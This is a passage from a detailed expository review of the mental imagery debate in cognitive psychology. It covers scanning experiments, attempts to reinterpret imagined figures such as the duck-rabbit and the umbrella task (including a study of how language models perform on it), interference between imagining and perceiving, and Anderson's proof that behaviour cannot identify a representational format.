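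Pylyshyn can still explain why the distance effect survived, because his explanation never depended on what the assistants expected. Participants in both groups still had to imagine scanning a map, and they knew that scanning farther takes longer.

Other researchers tested whether people can predict the results of imagery experiments. In 1980, Mitchell and Richman described a scanning experiment to people, who guessed that longer distances would take longer. Anyone can also predict that a longer run takes more time, so this does not show that people in real experiments produce the result by guessing it. In 1985, Michel Denis and Maryvonne Carfantan found that people often failed to predict the results of scanning and other imagery experiments. Pylyshyn replied that questions about experiments test people's amateur theories of psychology, while his theory concerns their knowledge of what they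 would see if they were really looking. His reply is consistent with his theory, and it means that failed predictions count mainly against demand characteristics, because people who cannot guess a result are unlikely to be producing it to please the experimenter.

### Scanning without instructions to scan

A better way to test both objections is to give people a task with a right answer and not mention images, scanning or movement. Finke and Pinker did this in 1982 with the arrow-and-dots task that Borst and Kosslyn later adapted. People still took longer when the dots were farther away, and they reported extending an imaginary line from the arrow until it reached a dot or an empty area.

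In 1983, Finke and Pinker showed people where the arrow would appear well before it did. Distance then made no difference, presumably because people could work out the direction of each dot in advance and then only had to compare it with the arrow. The task was the same, so it is hard to see why people would try to please the experimenter, or act out a movement, only when they had no warning. The result also answers Pylyshyn's complaint by giving imagery theorists a condition that determines whether people scan.

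Pinker, Choate and Finke (1984), in *Mental extrapolation in patterns constructed from memory*, repeated the experiment with 45 students. The arrow appeared immediately after the dots vanished, 2 seconds later or 10 seconds later. The effect of distance did not differ significantly between the delays, which makes it unlikely that people were relying on a rapidly fading visual trace. For distances from 1.5 to 12 centimeters, the average times fitted the line

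```
time in milliseconds = 1,011 + 19.4 × distance in centimeters
```

A dot 12 centimeters away therefore took about 175 milliseconds longer than one 3 centimeters away.

When the tip of the arrow was right where the dot had been, however, people were slower than the line predicts, and they missed 37 percent of the dots. At distances of 3 to 12 centimeters, they missed about 8 percent. Pinker and colleagues attributed this to small errors in memory. If someone remembers a dot half a centimeter to one side of its true position, a dot 1 centimeter away seems about 27° off the arrow's line, but a dot 10 centimeters away seems only about 3° off.

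In a second experiment, 48 other students heard a full description of the task and guessed the results. They correctly predicted that times would rise with distance, but not that people would be slow at the shortest distance. They also expected more errors at longer distances, the opposite of what had happened. So the people who did the task were not just acting out what students expect.

Finke and Pinker had already argued against tacit knowledge on the grounds that people failed to predict the result at the shortest distance. Pylyshyn replied that people did predict the general increase in response time with distance, which is the effect in dispute, and that something else probably caused the odd result at the shortest distance. The experimenters had not predicted that result either. Pylyshyn is right that one set of response times can have several causes. But his reply only defends the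 tacit knowledge explanation, and gives no reason to think that people in the arrow task were simulating anything.

His stronger argument is that people who do the arrow task can see the surface on which the dots appeared, so they can attach each remembered dot to a visible location. The distances would then be on the screen rather than in a mental image. *Mental Imagery – Eyes Open and Shut* supports part of this argument. It notes that people consistently scan faster with their eyes open and their attention on a visible scene, and attributes the difference to attention moving across the scene.

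Pinker and colleagues did not think that a visible surface could explain the effect by itself, because the mind might represent the surface as coordinates and never process the points in between. They still tried the task without a screen. Sixteen students memorized three dots and a numbered grid, closed their eyes, and heard each arrow described by a clock-face direction and two coordinates, such as "2 o'clock, 3, 7". Their response times increased over the three longest distances, but were longer at the shortest distance than at the two in the middle. The researchers again attributed this to errors in memory. The students' drawings of the dots were inaccurate enough to put a nearby dot almost 10° out of line with the arrow, and 10° was the limit for counting as a hit.

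The experiment without a screen is weaker evidence than the others. People took about six seconds to answer, far longer than in other scanning experiments, so they had time to do many things besides scan. Pylyshyn suggested that they imagined extending a line because that is what they would do with a real arrow and a ruler, and that they reached the answer in some other way, which he did not specify.

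Borst and Kosslyn ruled out another explanation, that distant dots were harder to judge because other dots lay closer to the same line of sight. They arranged their arrows so that the angle to the nearest wrong dot was not significantly related to distance, and they still found the scanning effect.

### How far the objections reach

The arrow experiments show that people sometimes take longer over longer distances without being told to scan, but they do not establish that the same process was at work in the original map experiments. Borst, Kosslyn and Denis (2006), in *Different cognitive processes in two image-scanning paradigms*, gave the same people both tasks with matched patterns of colored dots. People scanned more slowly in the map-style task, and those who scanned quickly in one task did not consistently do so in the other. The researchers concluded that people mainly transform the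 image in the map-style task and mainly shift their attention in the arrow task. The map-style instructions asked people to imagine a moving spot, which may account for some of the difference. Even so, results from the arrow task cannot be used to defend results obtained by asking people to imagine movement.

The tacit knowledge objection is strongest against results that depend on such instructions, and against those in which people decide when they have finished. No one can check whether a person has "seen" the lighthouse on an imagined map, or whether an imagined elephant has overflowed. The arrow task, by contrast, has a right answer, which people try to give quickly. For the objection to apply, they would have to delay their answers for no obvious reason.

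The finding that people are slower to find details in small images is also vulnerable. People know that small things are hard to make out, and Pylyshyn argues that anyone who imagines a tiny mouse properly will leave out its whiskers. An obvious test would compare a small, sharp image with a large, blurry one, but he knew of nobody who had tried it. He thought the result was certain, because anyone who took longer to find details in the sharp image would have misunderstood the word "blurry". If so, no result could count against him. His explanation of the size effect is simpler than Kosslyn's, but it has the weakness he found in Kosslyn's "blink".

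Neither objection weakens the memory results much, because wanting to please an experimenter does not improve memory. The objections also have little force against the rotation results. In his 1981 paper, Pylyshyn argued that instructions and the form of the task could change both scanning and rotation in ways that reflected people's beliefs, but he later exempted the basic rotation effect. Kosslyn, Thompson and Ganis therefore had some justification for saying in their 2002 reply that tacit knowledge does not completely explain imagery, although Pylyshyn had never claimed that it did.

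## Tests of finding something new in a mental image

Some researchers stopped timing people as they scanned imagined maps and instead tested whether they could notice something new in a mental image. Knowing that long trips take time may slow people's scanning, but it will not help them make such a discovery. For example, someone who takes a drawing for a duck can look at it again and see a rabbit, but would have nothing to look at again if they had kept only the description "a duck facing left". If people can find a rabbit in an image that they formed as a duck, the image must contain more than their first interpretation.

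*Reinterpreting Visual Patterns in Mental Imagery* (Finke, Pinker and Farah, 1989) explains the reasoning with two imaginary machines. Each has a camera pointed at a checkerboard, stores the pattern as a grid, and checks whether the pieces form an X. When someone takes the board away, one machine keeps the grid and the other keeps only its answer. If someone later asks whether the pieces formed a tilted plus sign, which is an X whose lines cross at right angles, only the machine with the grid can check.

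However, a machine that kept a list of the occupied squares would also find the plus sign. Finding something new in an image therefore shows that people have kept the geometry of the figure, but it doesn't show which format they used.

### An imagined duck-rabbit

In 1985, Deborah Chambers and Daniel Reisberg tried the test with the duck-rabbit, a drawing in which the duck's bill doubles as the rabbit's ears. *Neither Pictures Nor Propositions* (Reisberg and Chambers, 1986) describes the experiment. Fifteen people who did not know the drawing first looked at other ambiguous figures to learn what they would be looking for. They then saw the duck-rabbit for five seconds, which pilot tests had suggested was long enough to memorize it but too short to find both animals. After practicing on another drawing, which can be seen as a chef or a dog, they recalled the duck-rabbit and searched their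 mental image for the second animal, with hints about where to look.

None of the 15 people found the second animal in their mental image, but all of them found it in the drawings they then made from memory. In further experiments, people made 40 attempts with the duck-rabbit, an ambiguous staircase and the Necker cube, a line drawing of a cube that seems to face first one way and then the other. Nobody found the second interpretation in a mental image, but people found it in 36 of the 40 attempts after drawing the figure. Other people who saw only the drawings could also find both interpretations in them.

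Both sides have trouble explaining this result. People who can draw a duck well enough to see a rabbit in the drawing must have kept the shape in some form, so a critic who says they kept only the idea of a duck has to explain how they could draw it. An imagery theorist has to explain why they could not see the rabbit until they had drawn the figure.

Reisberg and Chambers concluded that images are neither pictures nor propositions. They accepted that images preserve how things look, but thought that an image, like any thought, is already understood by the person who has it. A person thinking about tigers cannot wonder whether the thought is really about tigers. They thought that how an image looks to someone depends partly on how that person understands it, including which side they take to be the top.

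They tested this with a map of Texas lying on its side. Fifteen people memorized a series of abstract shapes, with Texas as the tenth, and mentally rotated each one. After rotating Texas upright, they were told that it resembled a familiar geographic form and tried to name it. Nobody could, although eight recognized it in their own drawings. Another 15 people left the image unrotated and thought of its left side as the top, and seven of them recognized Texas.

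If people turned a picture in an array, Texas should have ended up upright and become easier to recognize. Changing which side people treated as the top helped more. Hinton's structural descriptions would predict this, since they locate an object's parts relative to its own axes. People's inability to picture a cube on its corner is the same sort of evidence. But Reisberg and Chambers point out that the same thing happens in perception, where a square that someone turns in plain view looks like a tilted square rather than a diamond. Their result may therefore reflect how people recognize shapes in general.

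### Success with hints

Other researchers soon found that people could reverse the duck-rabbit in their minds with some help. In 1991, Ira Hyman and Ulric Neisser told people to look for another animal, and to treat the back of the head they had seen as the front of a different head. Eleven of 20 succeeded.

Peterson, Kihlstrom and colleagues (1992), in *Mental images can be ambiguous*, explained why such hints matter. To turn the duck into a rabbit, a person has to reinterpret the parts, so that the bill becomes ears, and also change which end is the front. People often reinterpreted parts of an image in all conditions, but they were more likely to swap front and back if something suggested it, such as a well-chosen practice figure. Chambers and Reisberg's chef/dog practice figure instead changes which way is up, so it may have taught their subjects to look for the wrong kind of change.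 With better practice figures, up to 40 percent of people found the second animal.

Hints make the successes harder to interpret, though. Someone who remembers that the duck had a long, divided bill, and then hears that another animal faces the other way, might work out that it has long ears and guess a rabbit. Slezak (1992), in *When Can Visual images Be Re-Interpreted?*, objected that such strategies look more like problem-solving than seeing.

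In *Mental image reversal and verbal recoding*, Brandimonte and Gerbino (1993) reported reversals without hints. They suspected that people name a figure to themselves as soon as they see it, then remember the name at the expense of the shape. So they had some people repeat "la-la" while looking at the duck-rabbit for two seconds, which makes silent naming difficult. With Hyman and Neisser's hints, 13 of 20 adults who said "la-la" found the second animal, compared with 5 of 20 who kept quiet. In another experiment, without hints, 8 who said "la-la" found it, compared with 1 who kept quiet. Saying "la-la" only after the drawing had gone did not help. Saying it while looking made no difference to six-year-olds, who rely less on naming what they see.

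These results show that the complete failure in 1985 does not always occur. They also suggest that people do worse when they remember a picture by its name. But Pylyshyn's descriptions are not in words, so there is no reason to think saying "la-la" would block them. People who could not name the duck might have kept an array of points, or a fuller list of the duck's parts and their positions.

### Noticing the second figure too soon

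A person who sees both animals while the drawing is still in view has not discovered the second one in a mental image. When Brandimonte and Gerbino showed the drawing for five seconds instead of two, 17 of 57 people reported both animals straight away, and the researchers had to exclude them. Others may have partly noticed the second animal, especially since they had learned from the practice figures that such drawings exist.

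Slezak found signs that this mattered. Each figure in these experiments looked like something else when rotated 90 degrees. A duckling, for example, became a rabbit. In the first study, people found the second interpretation in their rotated images 35 percent of the time, but nobody found it in the first figure they saw, before they knew there was anything to find. When other people memorized all the figures before learning about the task, they succeeded in only 8 of 100 attempts, and most of those successes involved two figures with details that gave the answer away. Even after studying a single figure for three minutes and drawing it from memory, people succeeded in only 2 of 23 attempts. Many who tried to reinterpret the rotated duckling said it was a duckling on its back.

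Mast and Kosslyn (2002), in *Visual mental images can be ambiguous*, also kept the purpose of their experiment secret. Their 44 participants memorized a drawing of a young woman that becomes an old woman when turned upside down. Eight noticed this while memorizing it. Sixteen of the other 36 found the second face after turning the image in their minds, and 20 never did. Success correlated with scores on a separate test of mental rotation but not with other imagery abilities, which suggests that the people who succeeded really were turning something.

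The participants had some visual help, however, because they saw fragments of the drawing as they turned the mental image. People who saw only the fragments picked the right interpretation no more often than chance, so memory must have contributed, but all of them thought the fragments might show a face.

In *Reinterpretation in visual imagery is possible without visual cues*, Kamermans, Pouw and colleagues (2017) removed the fragments and explained ambiguous figures only after people had memorized the ones in the test. The figures were outlines of animals that become other animals when turned upside down: a seal and a doe, a swan and an elephant, a penguin and a giraffe. Students studied each for 30 seconds. In the condition that relied on visual imagery alone, 36 students had seen only the expected animal. They closed their eyes, turned the mental image upside down and tried to say what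 it had become.

Eleven of the 36 (31 percent) named a suitable animal without further hints. This is the best evidence that people can reinterpret a memorized picture with nothing in view. The rate varied by figure: six of nine students succeeded with the swan and elephant, but only five of 27 with the other two. The experiment also had no comparison group that simply guessed, and another animal was an obvious guess because all the figures the students had memorized were animals.

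People can sometimes find a new interpretation in a mental image, though far less often than in a drawing. Nobody should be able to do this if images are only interpretations, but nearly everyone should if people can inspect images as freely as pictures. Imagery theorists can explain the failures by saying that images fade or lack detail, and their opponents can explain the successes by saying that the description underlying an image includes geometric information.

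### Building an umbrella from letters

Finke and colleagues avoided the problem of early discovery by describing the figure in steps, without ever showing it, and having people assemble it in their minds. In their first experiment, 12 students imagined pairs of familiar shapes on top of or next to each other, such as an X over an H, and reported anything new they could see. Together they reported 120 new geometric shapes, such as triangles, and 39 new letters, numbers or objects. An X over an H can look like a butterfly.

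In the second experiment, the same students changed an imagined figure several times and then named the result. In one sequence they started with a K, put a square containing a circle to its left, and turned everything 90 degrees to the left, which makes a television set with an antenna. Their drawings showed that they had built the figure correctly in 43 of 72 attempts. They named the intended object in 25 of those 43 attempts and another fitting object in five, a success rate of 70 percent. They never named a fitting object in the 14 attempts where they had built the wrong figure. If they had been guessing from the words of the instructions, mistakes in the image should have mattered less.

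The third experiment tested guessing directly. Twelve new students tried to predict the final object after every step. The best-known sequence goes as follows:

```
1. Imagine a capital D.
2. Turn it 90 degrees to the left.
3. Put a capital J at the bottom.
```

The result looks like an umbrella. Across all six sequences, nobody guessed the object after the first step, and people guessed it in only three of 72 attempts after the second. When they had built the final figure correctly, they identified it 48 percent of the time. The umbrella was unusually easy, with 10 successes in 11 attempts. The success rate for the other five objects averaged about a third.

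Finke and colleagues concluded that images contain information about shape that people have not yet interpreted. Nothing about J as a letter would lead anyone to an umbrella. They thought the duck-rabbit was harder because a person has to change the roles of all its parts at once, whereas the umbrella instructions already give the orientation of each part. The visual system may assign these roles at an early, automatic stage that images do not go through, or the parts of an image may fade too quickly for the whole figure to reverse.

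Their conclusion about shape seems right, but it does not require an array. A description could also lead to the umbrella:

```
D                 straight edge on the left, curve on the right
turned left       straight edge at the bottom, curve at the top
with J below      the same, plus an upright line from the middle
                  of the straight edge, with a hook at its foot
```

To turn the D, a person only has to replace "left" with "bottom" and "right" with "top". Anyone who knows that an umbrella has a domed top, a central shaft and a hooked handle can then recognize one from the last entry. The triangles in the first experiment are harder to find this way, because a description of an H and an X does not include where their lines cross. A person would have to calculate those crossings, whereas in an array they are present as soon as both letters are.

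### Language models and the umbrella task

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, take in and produce text, so they can be used to test whether the umbrella task requires pictures. In *Artificial Phantasia*, McCarty and Morales (2025) gave several of these models 60 sets of instructions. Twelve came from the 1989 experiments, and the other 48 were new, so they could not have been in the models' training data. For example, two lowercase o's side by side, with a third on top and a v underneath, can make an ice cream cone, a bunch of balloons or a bouquet.

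They also tested 100 people, each on 15 of the 60 items. People heard recorded instructions, which they could replay, and had to imagine the shapes without drawing. Because many items had more than one good answer, 376 other people rated how well each answer fitted a picture of the finished figure, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("completely"). These raters gave high marks to answers that merely repeated the letters, such as "bd", so the researchers also rated all the answers and averaged the two sets of ratings. Half of each score therefore depends on the judgment of the people who designed the study.

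| Who did the task | Average score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 3.65 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 3.35 |
| o3-Pro (OpenAI) | 3.31 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 3.13 |
| People | 2.85 |
| o4-mini (OpenAI) | 2.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 2.65 |
| Qwen 3 VL (Alibaba), trained on text and pictures | 1.99 |
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba), text version | 1.58 |

Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and o3-Pro clearly did better than people. McCarty and Morales say o3 did too, but its lead doesn't meet the strict threshold they set to correct for multiple comparisons. All the models date from 2025, and current ones may well do better. The models always gave an answer, while people said 54 times that they did not know.

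GPT-5 did better when it could write more reasoning before answering. Its average score rose from 2.04 with minimal reasoning to 2.53 with low, 2.97 with medium and 3.35 with high, although the last increase was not statistically significant. When o3 used an image generator to draw the figure at each step, its score fell from 3.13 to 2.77. Two weaker models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, did about equally well with and without drawings.

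McCarty and Morales consider three hypotheses about how the models solve the task. A model that has learned only from text might use purely propositional imagery, since everything it knows about shapes comes from words. A model that has also learned from pictures might store that knowledge in a language-like form and use it as a shortcut. Or such a model might form something like a picture internally and inspect it. They think the models most likely solved the task by manipulating language, because the models did not generate pictures unless told to, longer reasoning helped, and image generators are bad at combining parts correctly.

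These results don't settle the format of the models' representations. A model's input and output are text, but in between it computes with long lists of numbers, which could encode a layout of the figure. McCarty and Morales cite evidence that models trained on text can develop internal representations that match a spatial layout. Longer reasoning should help whether a model updates a list of parts or a map, and a model could even type out a grid of characters as it reasons. The poor results with drawings may reflect mistakes by the image generator, not how o3 represents shapes when it works without the generator.

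The scores also cannot distinguish between the two propositional hypotheses. The best models accept pictures as input, so their success does not show that learning from text alone is enough. In the closest comparison, between the two Qwen models, the one trained on pictures scored somewhat higher, but the difference was not statistically significant and both did badly.

The results weaken the claim that the task requires pictures. That claim can be true only if the best models form pictures internally, and the study gives no evidence that they do. The human results also weaken it, since people who reported more vivid imagery did not do better, and the one participant who reported no imagery had the fifth-highest score. But Finke and colleagues concluded only that images preserve geometry, and that conclusion is compatible with a model solving the task from a description.

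It is also risky to infer from the models how people do the task. A model can reread its written reasoning, while the people in the study had to keep each figure in mind. People might use a picture-like medium for a task that a system with a better memory can solve from a list. Even for the models, researchers would need to examine the models' internal states to choose between the three hypotheses.

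## Interference between imagining and perceiving

If people form visual images with part of the visual system, imagining a scene should make it harder to see something else at the same time. It should disrupt seeing more than hearing, and imagining a sound should do the reverse. Psychologists call this pattern selective interference. If visual images merely took more effort than imagined sounds, they should disrupt both seeing and hearing more than imagined sounds do. Selective interference therefore suggests that imagining and perceiving share something specific to each sense.

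### Pointing and speaking

Lee Brooks published the best-known experiment of this kind in 1968, in *Spatial and Verbal Components of the Act of Recall*. People memorized a block letter, such as the F below, then went around its corners from memory, answering "yes" for each corner at the very top or bottom and "no" for the others.

```
2-----------3
|           |
|   5-------4
|   |
|   6-----7
|         |
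|   9-----8
|   |
1---10
```

Starting at corner 1, the correct answers are three yeses, six noes and a yes. People answered by speaking, by tapping with one hand for "yes" and the other for "no", or by pointing to a Y or an N on a sheet. The pairs of letters on the sheet were staggered, so people had to look carefully to find the next one. For comparison, people also memorized sentences such as "A bird in the hand is not in the bush" and answered whether each word in turn was a noun. The table gives the average times in seconds.

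| What people recalled | Pointing | Tapping | Speaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corners of a letter | 28.2 | 14.1 | 11.3 |
| Words of a sentence | 9.8 | 7.8 | 13.8 |

For the letter, pointing took two and a half times as long as speaking, but for the sentence it took less time, so pointing is not just a slow way to answer. Tapping also uses the hands, yet for the letter it was only a little slower than speaking. Brooks concluded that recalling the letter and guiding the finger by sight compete for the same equipment. But he also found a conflict when people closed their eyes and felt for raised Ys and Ns, which suggests that the shared equipment deals with space and is not specifically visual.

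### Faint signals

Segal and Fusella (1970), in *Influence of Imaged Pictures and Sounds on Detection of Visual and Auditory Signals*, used tasks with less of a spatial element. People imagined a sight or a sound while trying to detect a faint signal, such as a small blue arrow or a note on a harmonica. Someone absorbed in an image might simply become less willing to report a signal, so the researchers used a measure of sensitivity that also takes false alarms into account:

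```
d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)
```

Here z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. Suppose a person reports a signal on 84 percent of the trials that contain one and on 16 percent of the empty trials. Their d' is 1 − (−1) = 2. If the person becomes more cautious, the rates might fall to 50 and 2 percent, but d' stays at about 2. If imagining makes the signal harder to detect, the rates might become 69 and 31 percent, and d' falls to 1.

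People were less sensitive to visual signals when they imagined sights than when they imagined sounds, and the reverse was true for auditory signals. Selective interference predicts this pattern.

Psychologists call the interference of visual imagery with vision the Perky effect, after Cheves Perky, who studied it in 1910. In *Visual imagery is not always like visual perception*, Arterberry, Craver-Lemley and Reeves argue that the effect counts against both extreme views of imagery. They conclude that images have more than symbolic properties, but that these properties differ from those of vision in both space and time. Their claim that images are more than symbolic assumes that a symbolic representation would not interfere with seeing, an assumption that opponents of mental pictures reject.

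### What conflicts with pointing

Brooks's student Brian Byrne tried to find out which part of recall conflicts with pointing. *Item Concreteness and Spatial Location as Sources of Conflict* (Byrne, 1972) reports experiments in which people memorized a list and then went through it from memory, answering, for example, whether each item was an animal. They answered aloud or by pointing to staggered Ys and Ns, as in Brooks's experiment. Each condition had 12 people.

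| What people learned | Extra time for pointing |
|---|---|
| Ten farm words, heard | none |
| The same words, with a picture of the whole scene | 3.2 seconds |
| The same words, with separate pictures stacked in one place | 0.6 seconds (not significant) |
| Parts of a house from chimney to lawn, heard | 1.5 seconds |

The stack of pictures did not produce the conflict, so picturing things is not enough to cause it. Pointing also slowed people down when they had learned abstract words, such as "truth" and "justice", from a sheet on which each word had its own position. The conflict depended on whether people remembered the items as laid out in space, not on how easily they could picture each one.

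In another experiment, 20 people learned a grid of pictures. All 20 were much slower to point than to speak when the Ys and Ns stood in a column, but people pointed about as fast as they spoke when the letters were arranged like the pictures. Ten other people used a sheet with the same arrangement but with a drawing of the wrong item behind each pair of letters. The drawings slowed them only on their first attempt.

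A general conflict between seeing and imagining cannot explain why the matching sheet removed the difficulty, since people still had to look at it. Byrne suggested that people recall a layout by moving through its positions, sometimes with actual eye or head movements, and that a sheet with a different layout requires competing movements. If so, recalling the layout and using the sheet in Brooks's task may compete for control of where people look, and the interference would not show whether they are looking at an inner picture. Byrne did not extend this explanation to Segal and Fusella's results, but thought their effect was far smaller.

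### Similar tasks or similar content

Other researchers looked for selective interference in memory. In 1971, George Atwood reported that seeing a digit disrupted memory for phrases that people could picture, such as "nudist devouring a bird", while hearing one disrupted memory for abstract phrases. Byrne notes that Brooks, and Gordon Bower with two colleagues, failed to replicate Atwood's result. Salthouse (1975) reported firmer evidence that two memory tasks interfere with each other most when both use verbal information or both use spatial information.

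Anderson replied that such results might depend on what people were remembering, regardless of its format. Even if people store everything as propositions, their descriptions of two visible things will both include color, shape and size, while a description of a sound will include pitch and loudness. People should therefore confuse two visible things more easily than a visible thing and a sound. Kosslyn and Pomerantz had already acknowledged this possibility.

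Anderson pointed out that the interference is strongest over short delays, when people still remember these perceptual details. He and Rebecca Paulson had also found that memories of faces and of verbal descriptions interfered with each other, which would be surprising if people stored the two in entirely separate systems.

This is a good reply to the memory experiments, but it has to be extended to explain Brooks's result. The corners of an F don't look much like a column of Ys and Ns, and abstract words look even less like one. Anderson's explanation could still apply if the shared content is location. But then Byrne's matching sheet, which had the most in common with what people remembered, should have caused the most interference, and it caused almost none. The explanation therefore needs conflict as well as similarity, as when someone who remembers a pig at the top left must point to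 the third line of a column. A propositional theory can allow for this, since two statements about location can match or conflict.

To tell whether interference comes from shared content or a shared sense, researchers need one task that shares only the content with the imagery and another that shares only the sense. In 1980, Alan Baddeley and K. Lieberman had blindfolded people follow a moving source of sound, which is a spatial task but not a visual one. Others judged the brightness of a visual display, which is hardly spatial. Following the sound disrupted memory for an imagined layout more than judging brightness did. Smyth and Scholey likewise found that people remembered a series of positions worse if they heard tones from different places before recalling it. In these tasks, interference depended more on shared spatial content than on the sense people used.

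According to the review *Top-down influences on ambiguous perception*, visual noise made of dots flickering in random positions disrupts imagery but not tasks that only require holding visual information in mind. The dots have little in common with what people are imagining, and people don't have to remember them or respond to them. Similar content is therefore a poor explanation for the interference, so this result is better evidence than Brooks's that some imagery uses specifically visual machinery.

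### Imagining one of two competing patterns

When people imagine and perceive at the same time, the image may change how they pay attention to the signal. Pearson, Clifford and Tong (2008), in *The Functional Impact of Mental Imagery on Conscious Perception*, avoided this by having people imagine a pattern before looking at a display. They used binocular rivalry, in which each eye is shown a different picture and people usually see only one at a time, although neither picture changes.

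In these experiments, one eye saw green vertical stripes and the other saw red horizontal stripes. The display appeared briefly every 10.75 seconds, and people reported which pattern was dominant. When they did nothing between displays, they saw the same pattern as last time about 80 percent of the time. When seven people spent the gap imagining the pattern they had not just seen, they repeated the previous pattern much less often. Imagining the pattern they had just seen made repetition slightly more common, but not significantly so.

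In another experiment with five people, a random cue told them which pattern to imagine, and they later saw that pattern 74 percent of the time, against 50 percent expected by chance. The researchers sometimes rotated both sets of stripes by 22.5 or 45 degrees without changing their colors, and the bias toward the imagined pattern weakened as the angle increased. If people had only been thinking "green", they should have favored the green stripes equally at every angle. The bias also disappeared when the display was in a different place from the imagined pattern.

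People might have reported the imagined pattern because they thought they should. Pearson and colleagues therefore included fake displays with no real competition between the eyes, and people who did not know the hypothesis showed no bias on them. Verebélyi, Welker and colleagues (2026), in *Mental imagery modulates bistable perception in a modality-specific manner*, did not rely on people's reports of what they saw. They showed stripes moving in opposite directions and tracked an automatic eye movement that follows whichever direction a person sees. In about 57 percent of trials, the first direction people saw was the one they had imagined. This effect is smaller, and it may have come partly from the brief view of real motion that each trial included to show people what to imagine. But people who reported more vivid imagery showed a larger bias, which suggests that the imagining mattered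 too.

Verebélyi and colleagues found no equivalent effect for sound. Imagining a repeated tone did not change whether people heard an ambiguous series of tones as one stream or two. The rivalry effect also varies with what people imagine. In *From Imagining to Seeing*, Tomastikova and Silson (2026) found that more vivid images of people made a face more dominant, but that vivid images of buildings did not do the same for a house.

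Researchers now use the rivalry bias to measure imagery without relying on people's descriptions of it, including in people who say they have no imagery. The measure is imperfect, however. Studies have produced conflicting results on whether it is related to how vivid people say their images are. *Why indecisive trials matter* points out that the usual score leaves out every trial on which people see a mixture of the patterns, and that researchers often exclude people who report many mixtures.

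Pearson and colleagues compared imagery to weak perception because looking at a faint pattern biased people much as imagining it did. Pace et al. (2023), in *Different mechanisms for supporting mental imagery and perceptual representations*, tested this comparison by first showing people strong stripes, which makes the same stripes less likely to win the rivalry afterwards. Adding a faint visible pattern strengthened this effect, while adding an imagined pattern reversed it. Pace et al. concluded that imagery works largely by weakening the representation of what a person is not imagining. Imagery and perception can therefore affect the same rivalry through different mechanisms.

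### Sharing machinery without sharing a format

Even if imagery does use the visual system, images need not be depictive. Pearson and colleagues also showed people the two patterns on top of each other and asked them to attend to one. This biased later rivalry too, yet nobody thinks that attending to stripes requires a second picture of them. They did find differences between attention and imagery. Attention had its full effect after one second, while the effect of imagery grew over as long as 15 seconds, and a bright background eliminated the effect of imagery but not that of attention. Imagery is therefore not just attention under another name, but a description could still act on vision in a similar way. For example, a person might store

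```
ORIENTATION(STRIPES, VERTICAL)
LOCATION(STRIPES, CENTER)
```

and use these propositions to make the visual system more responsive to vertical stripes at the center. That would explain why the bias depends on angle and place.

An imagery theorist can reply that the resulting trace in the visual system is the image, since Kosslyn's own program fills its array from stored descriptions. The two sides then disagree about whether people use the trace to think, for example by inspecting it to answer a question. Rivalry experiments don't test this, because people only have to imagine a pattern and later report what they see.

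Pylyshyn's view that perception also uses descriptions allows another explanation of Brooks's result. To point to the next Y, people must work out its position relative to the last one. If they can keep track of only a few propositions about location at once, recalling the corners of an F will compete with guiding a finger, even though neither task involves a picture. This explanation fits rivalry less naturally, since rivalry depends on the eye, the place and the orientation of the stripes. But early vision could be picture-like even if images are not.

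Farah (1987) points out in *Is visual imagery really visual?* that imagery and perception could also have the same format without sharing any representations. Farah thought brain evidence could establish whether they share representations, but did not claim it would establish their format.

Pylyshyn accepted in 2002 that imagery and vision arguably share some mechanisms. He still defended what he called the null hypothesis, that imagery uses the same form of representation as other reasoning and differs only in being about how things look. He admitted that he did not really believe this, but thought nobody had yet clearly stated how else imagery differs. Selective interference makes the null hypothesis harder to defend, because its defenders must explain why thinking about how something looks makes a person worse at detecting a faint light. Similar content might explain this, but it does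 not explain the effect of random flickering dots well.

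## The proof that behavior cannot identify the format

Theorists on either side could usually match the other side's explanation of the rotation, scanning and interference experiments by changing the processes they assumed. Anderson argued in 1978 that this would always be possible, and offered a proof that a theory with one kind of representation can make the same predictions, including response times, as a theory with another kind. His critics objected more to the conclusion he drew than to the mathematics.

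### Encoding, transformation and response

Anderson divided mental processes into three kinds. Encoding (E) turns a stimulus S into an internal state, transformation (T) turns one internal state into another, and decoding (D) turns an internal state into a response R.

```
E(S) = I      the person takes in a stimulus
T(I) = J      the person changes the internal state
D(J) = R      the person responds
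```

An experimenter can observe S and R and measure the time between them, but cannot observe I or J. People may take in several stimuli at different times and combine them. Anderson allowed for this by treating a combination of internal states as another internal state.

A list of the possible internal states does not determine what each state stands for. Suppose the mind contains the formula GIVE(JOHN, MARY, BALL). This would normally mean that John gives Mary the ball, but under a strange theory, people could form it when they hear "Fred eats pizza". Anderson therefore counted the encoding process as part of a theory of representation. T and D are the processes that then use the representation.

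Now suppose that a rival theory has different internal states and its own encoding process, E*. Anderson showed that the rival can mimic the original if there is a suitable mapping, f, from the original's states to the rival's. The mapping has to be one-to-one, so that different states in the original always have different counterparts in the rival. There must also be a way to compute its inverse, f⁻¹, which leads from the rival's states back to the original's. Finally, every stimulus S must satisfy

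```
E(S) = f⁻¹(E*(S))
```

The two theories therefore assign corresponding states to a person who sees a given stimulus. Anderson called the whole condition the preservation of internal distinctions, because the rival preserves every difference between stimuli that the original does. The rival may also preserve additional differences, in which case f⁻¹ maps several of its states to a single state in the original. If both theories preserve exactly the same differences, each can mimic the other.

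### Building the mimic

The theorist is free to choose the rival's other processes. Anderson chose

```
T*(x) = f(T(f⁻¹(x)))
D*(x) = D(f⁻¹(x))
```

To transform a state, the rival translates it into the original's format, applies the original's transformation and translates the result back. To produce a response, it translates the state and applies the original's decoding process. When both theories keep the same differences, the proof takes three steps:

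```
1.  E*(S)    = f(E(S)) = f(I)         by the condition on f
2.  T*(f(I)) = f(T(f⁻¹(f(I))))        by the definition of T*
             = f(T(I)) = f(J)         because f⁻¹ undoes f
3.  D*(f(J)) = D(f⁻¹(f(J)))           by the definition of D*
             = D(J) = R               because f⁻¹ undoes f
```

If the original transforms its state 12 times before responding, the second step repeats 12 times. The rival is always in the state that corresponds to the original's, and it ends with the same response.

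A simple example is a machine that counts dots and prints double the number in words. One version stores numbers as Arabic numerals and another as Roman numerals, so f turns 12 into XII. Given twelve dots, the first version doubles 12 to get 24 and prints "twenty-four". The second starts with XII, translates it to 12, doubles it, translates 24 to XXIV and also prints "twenty-four". The second version could also double XII without translating it, by writing each letter twice to get XXIIII and then shortening IIII to IV.

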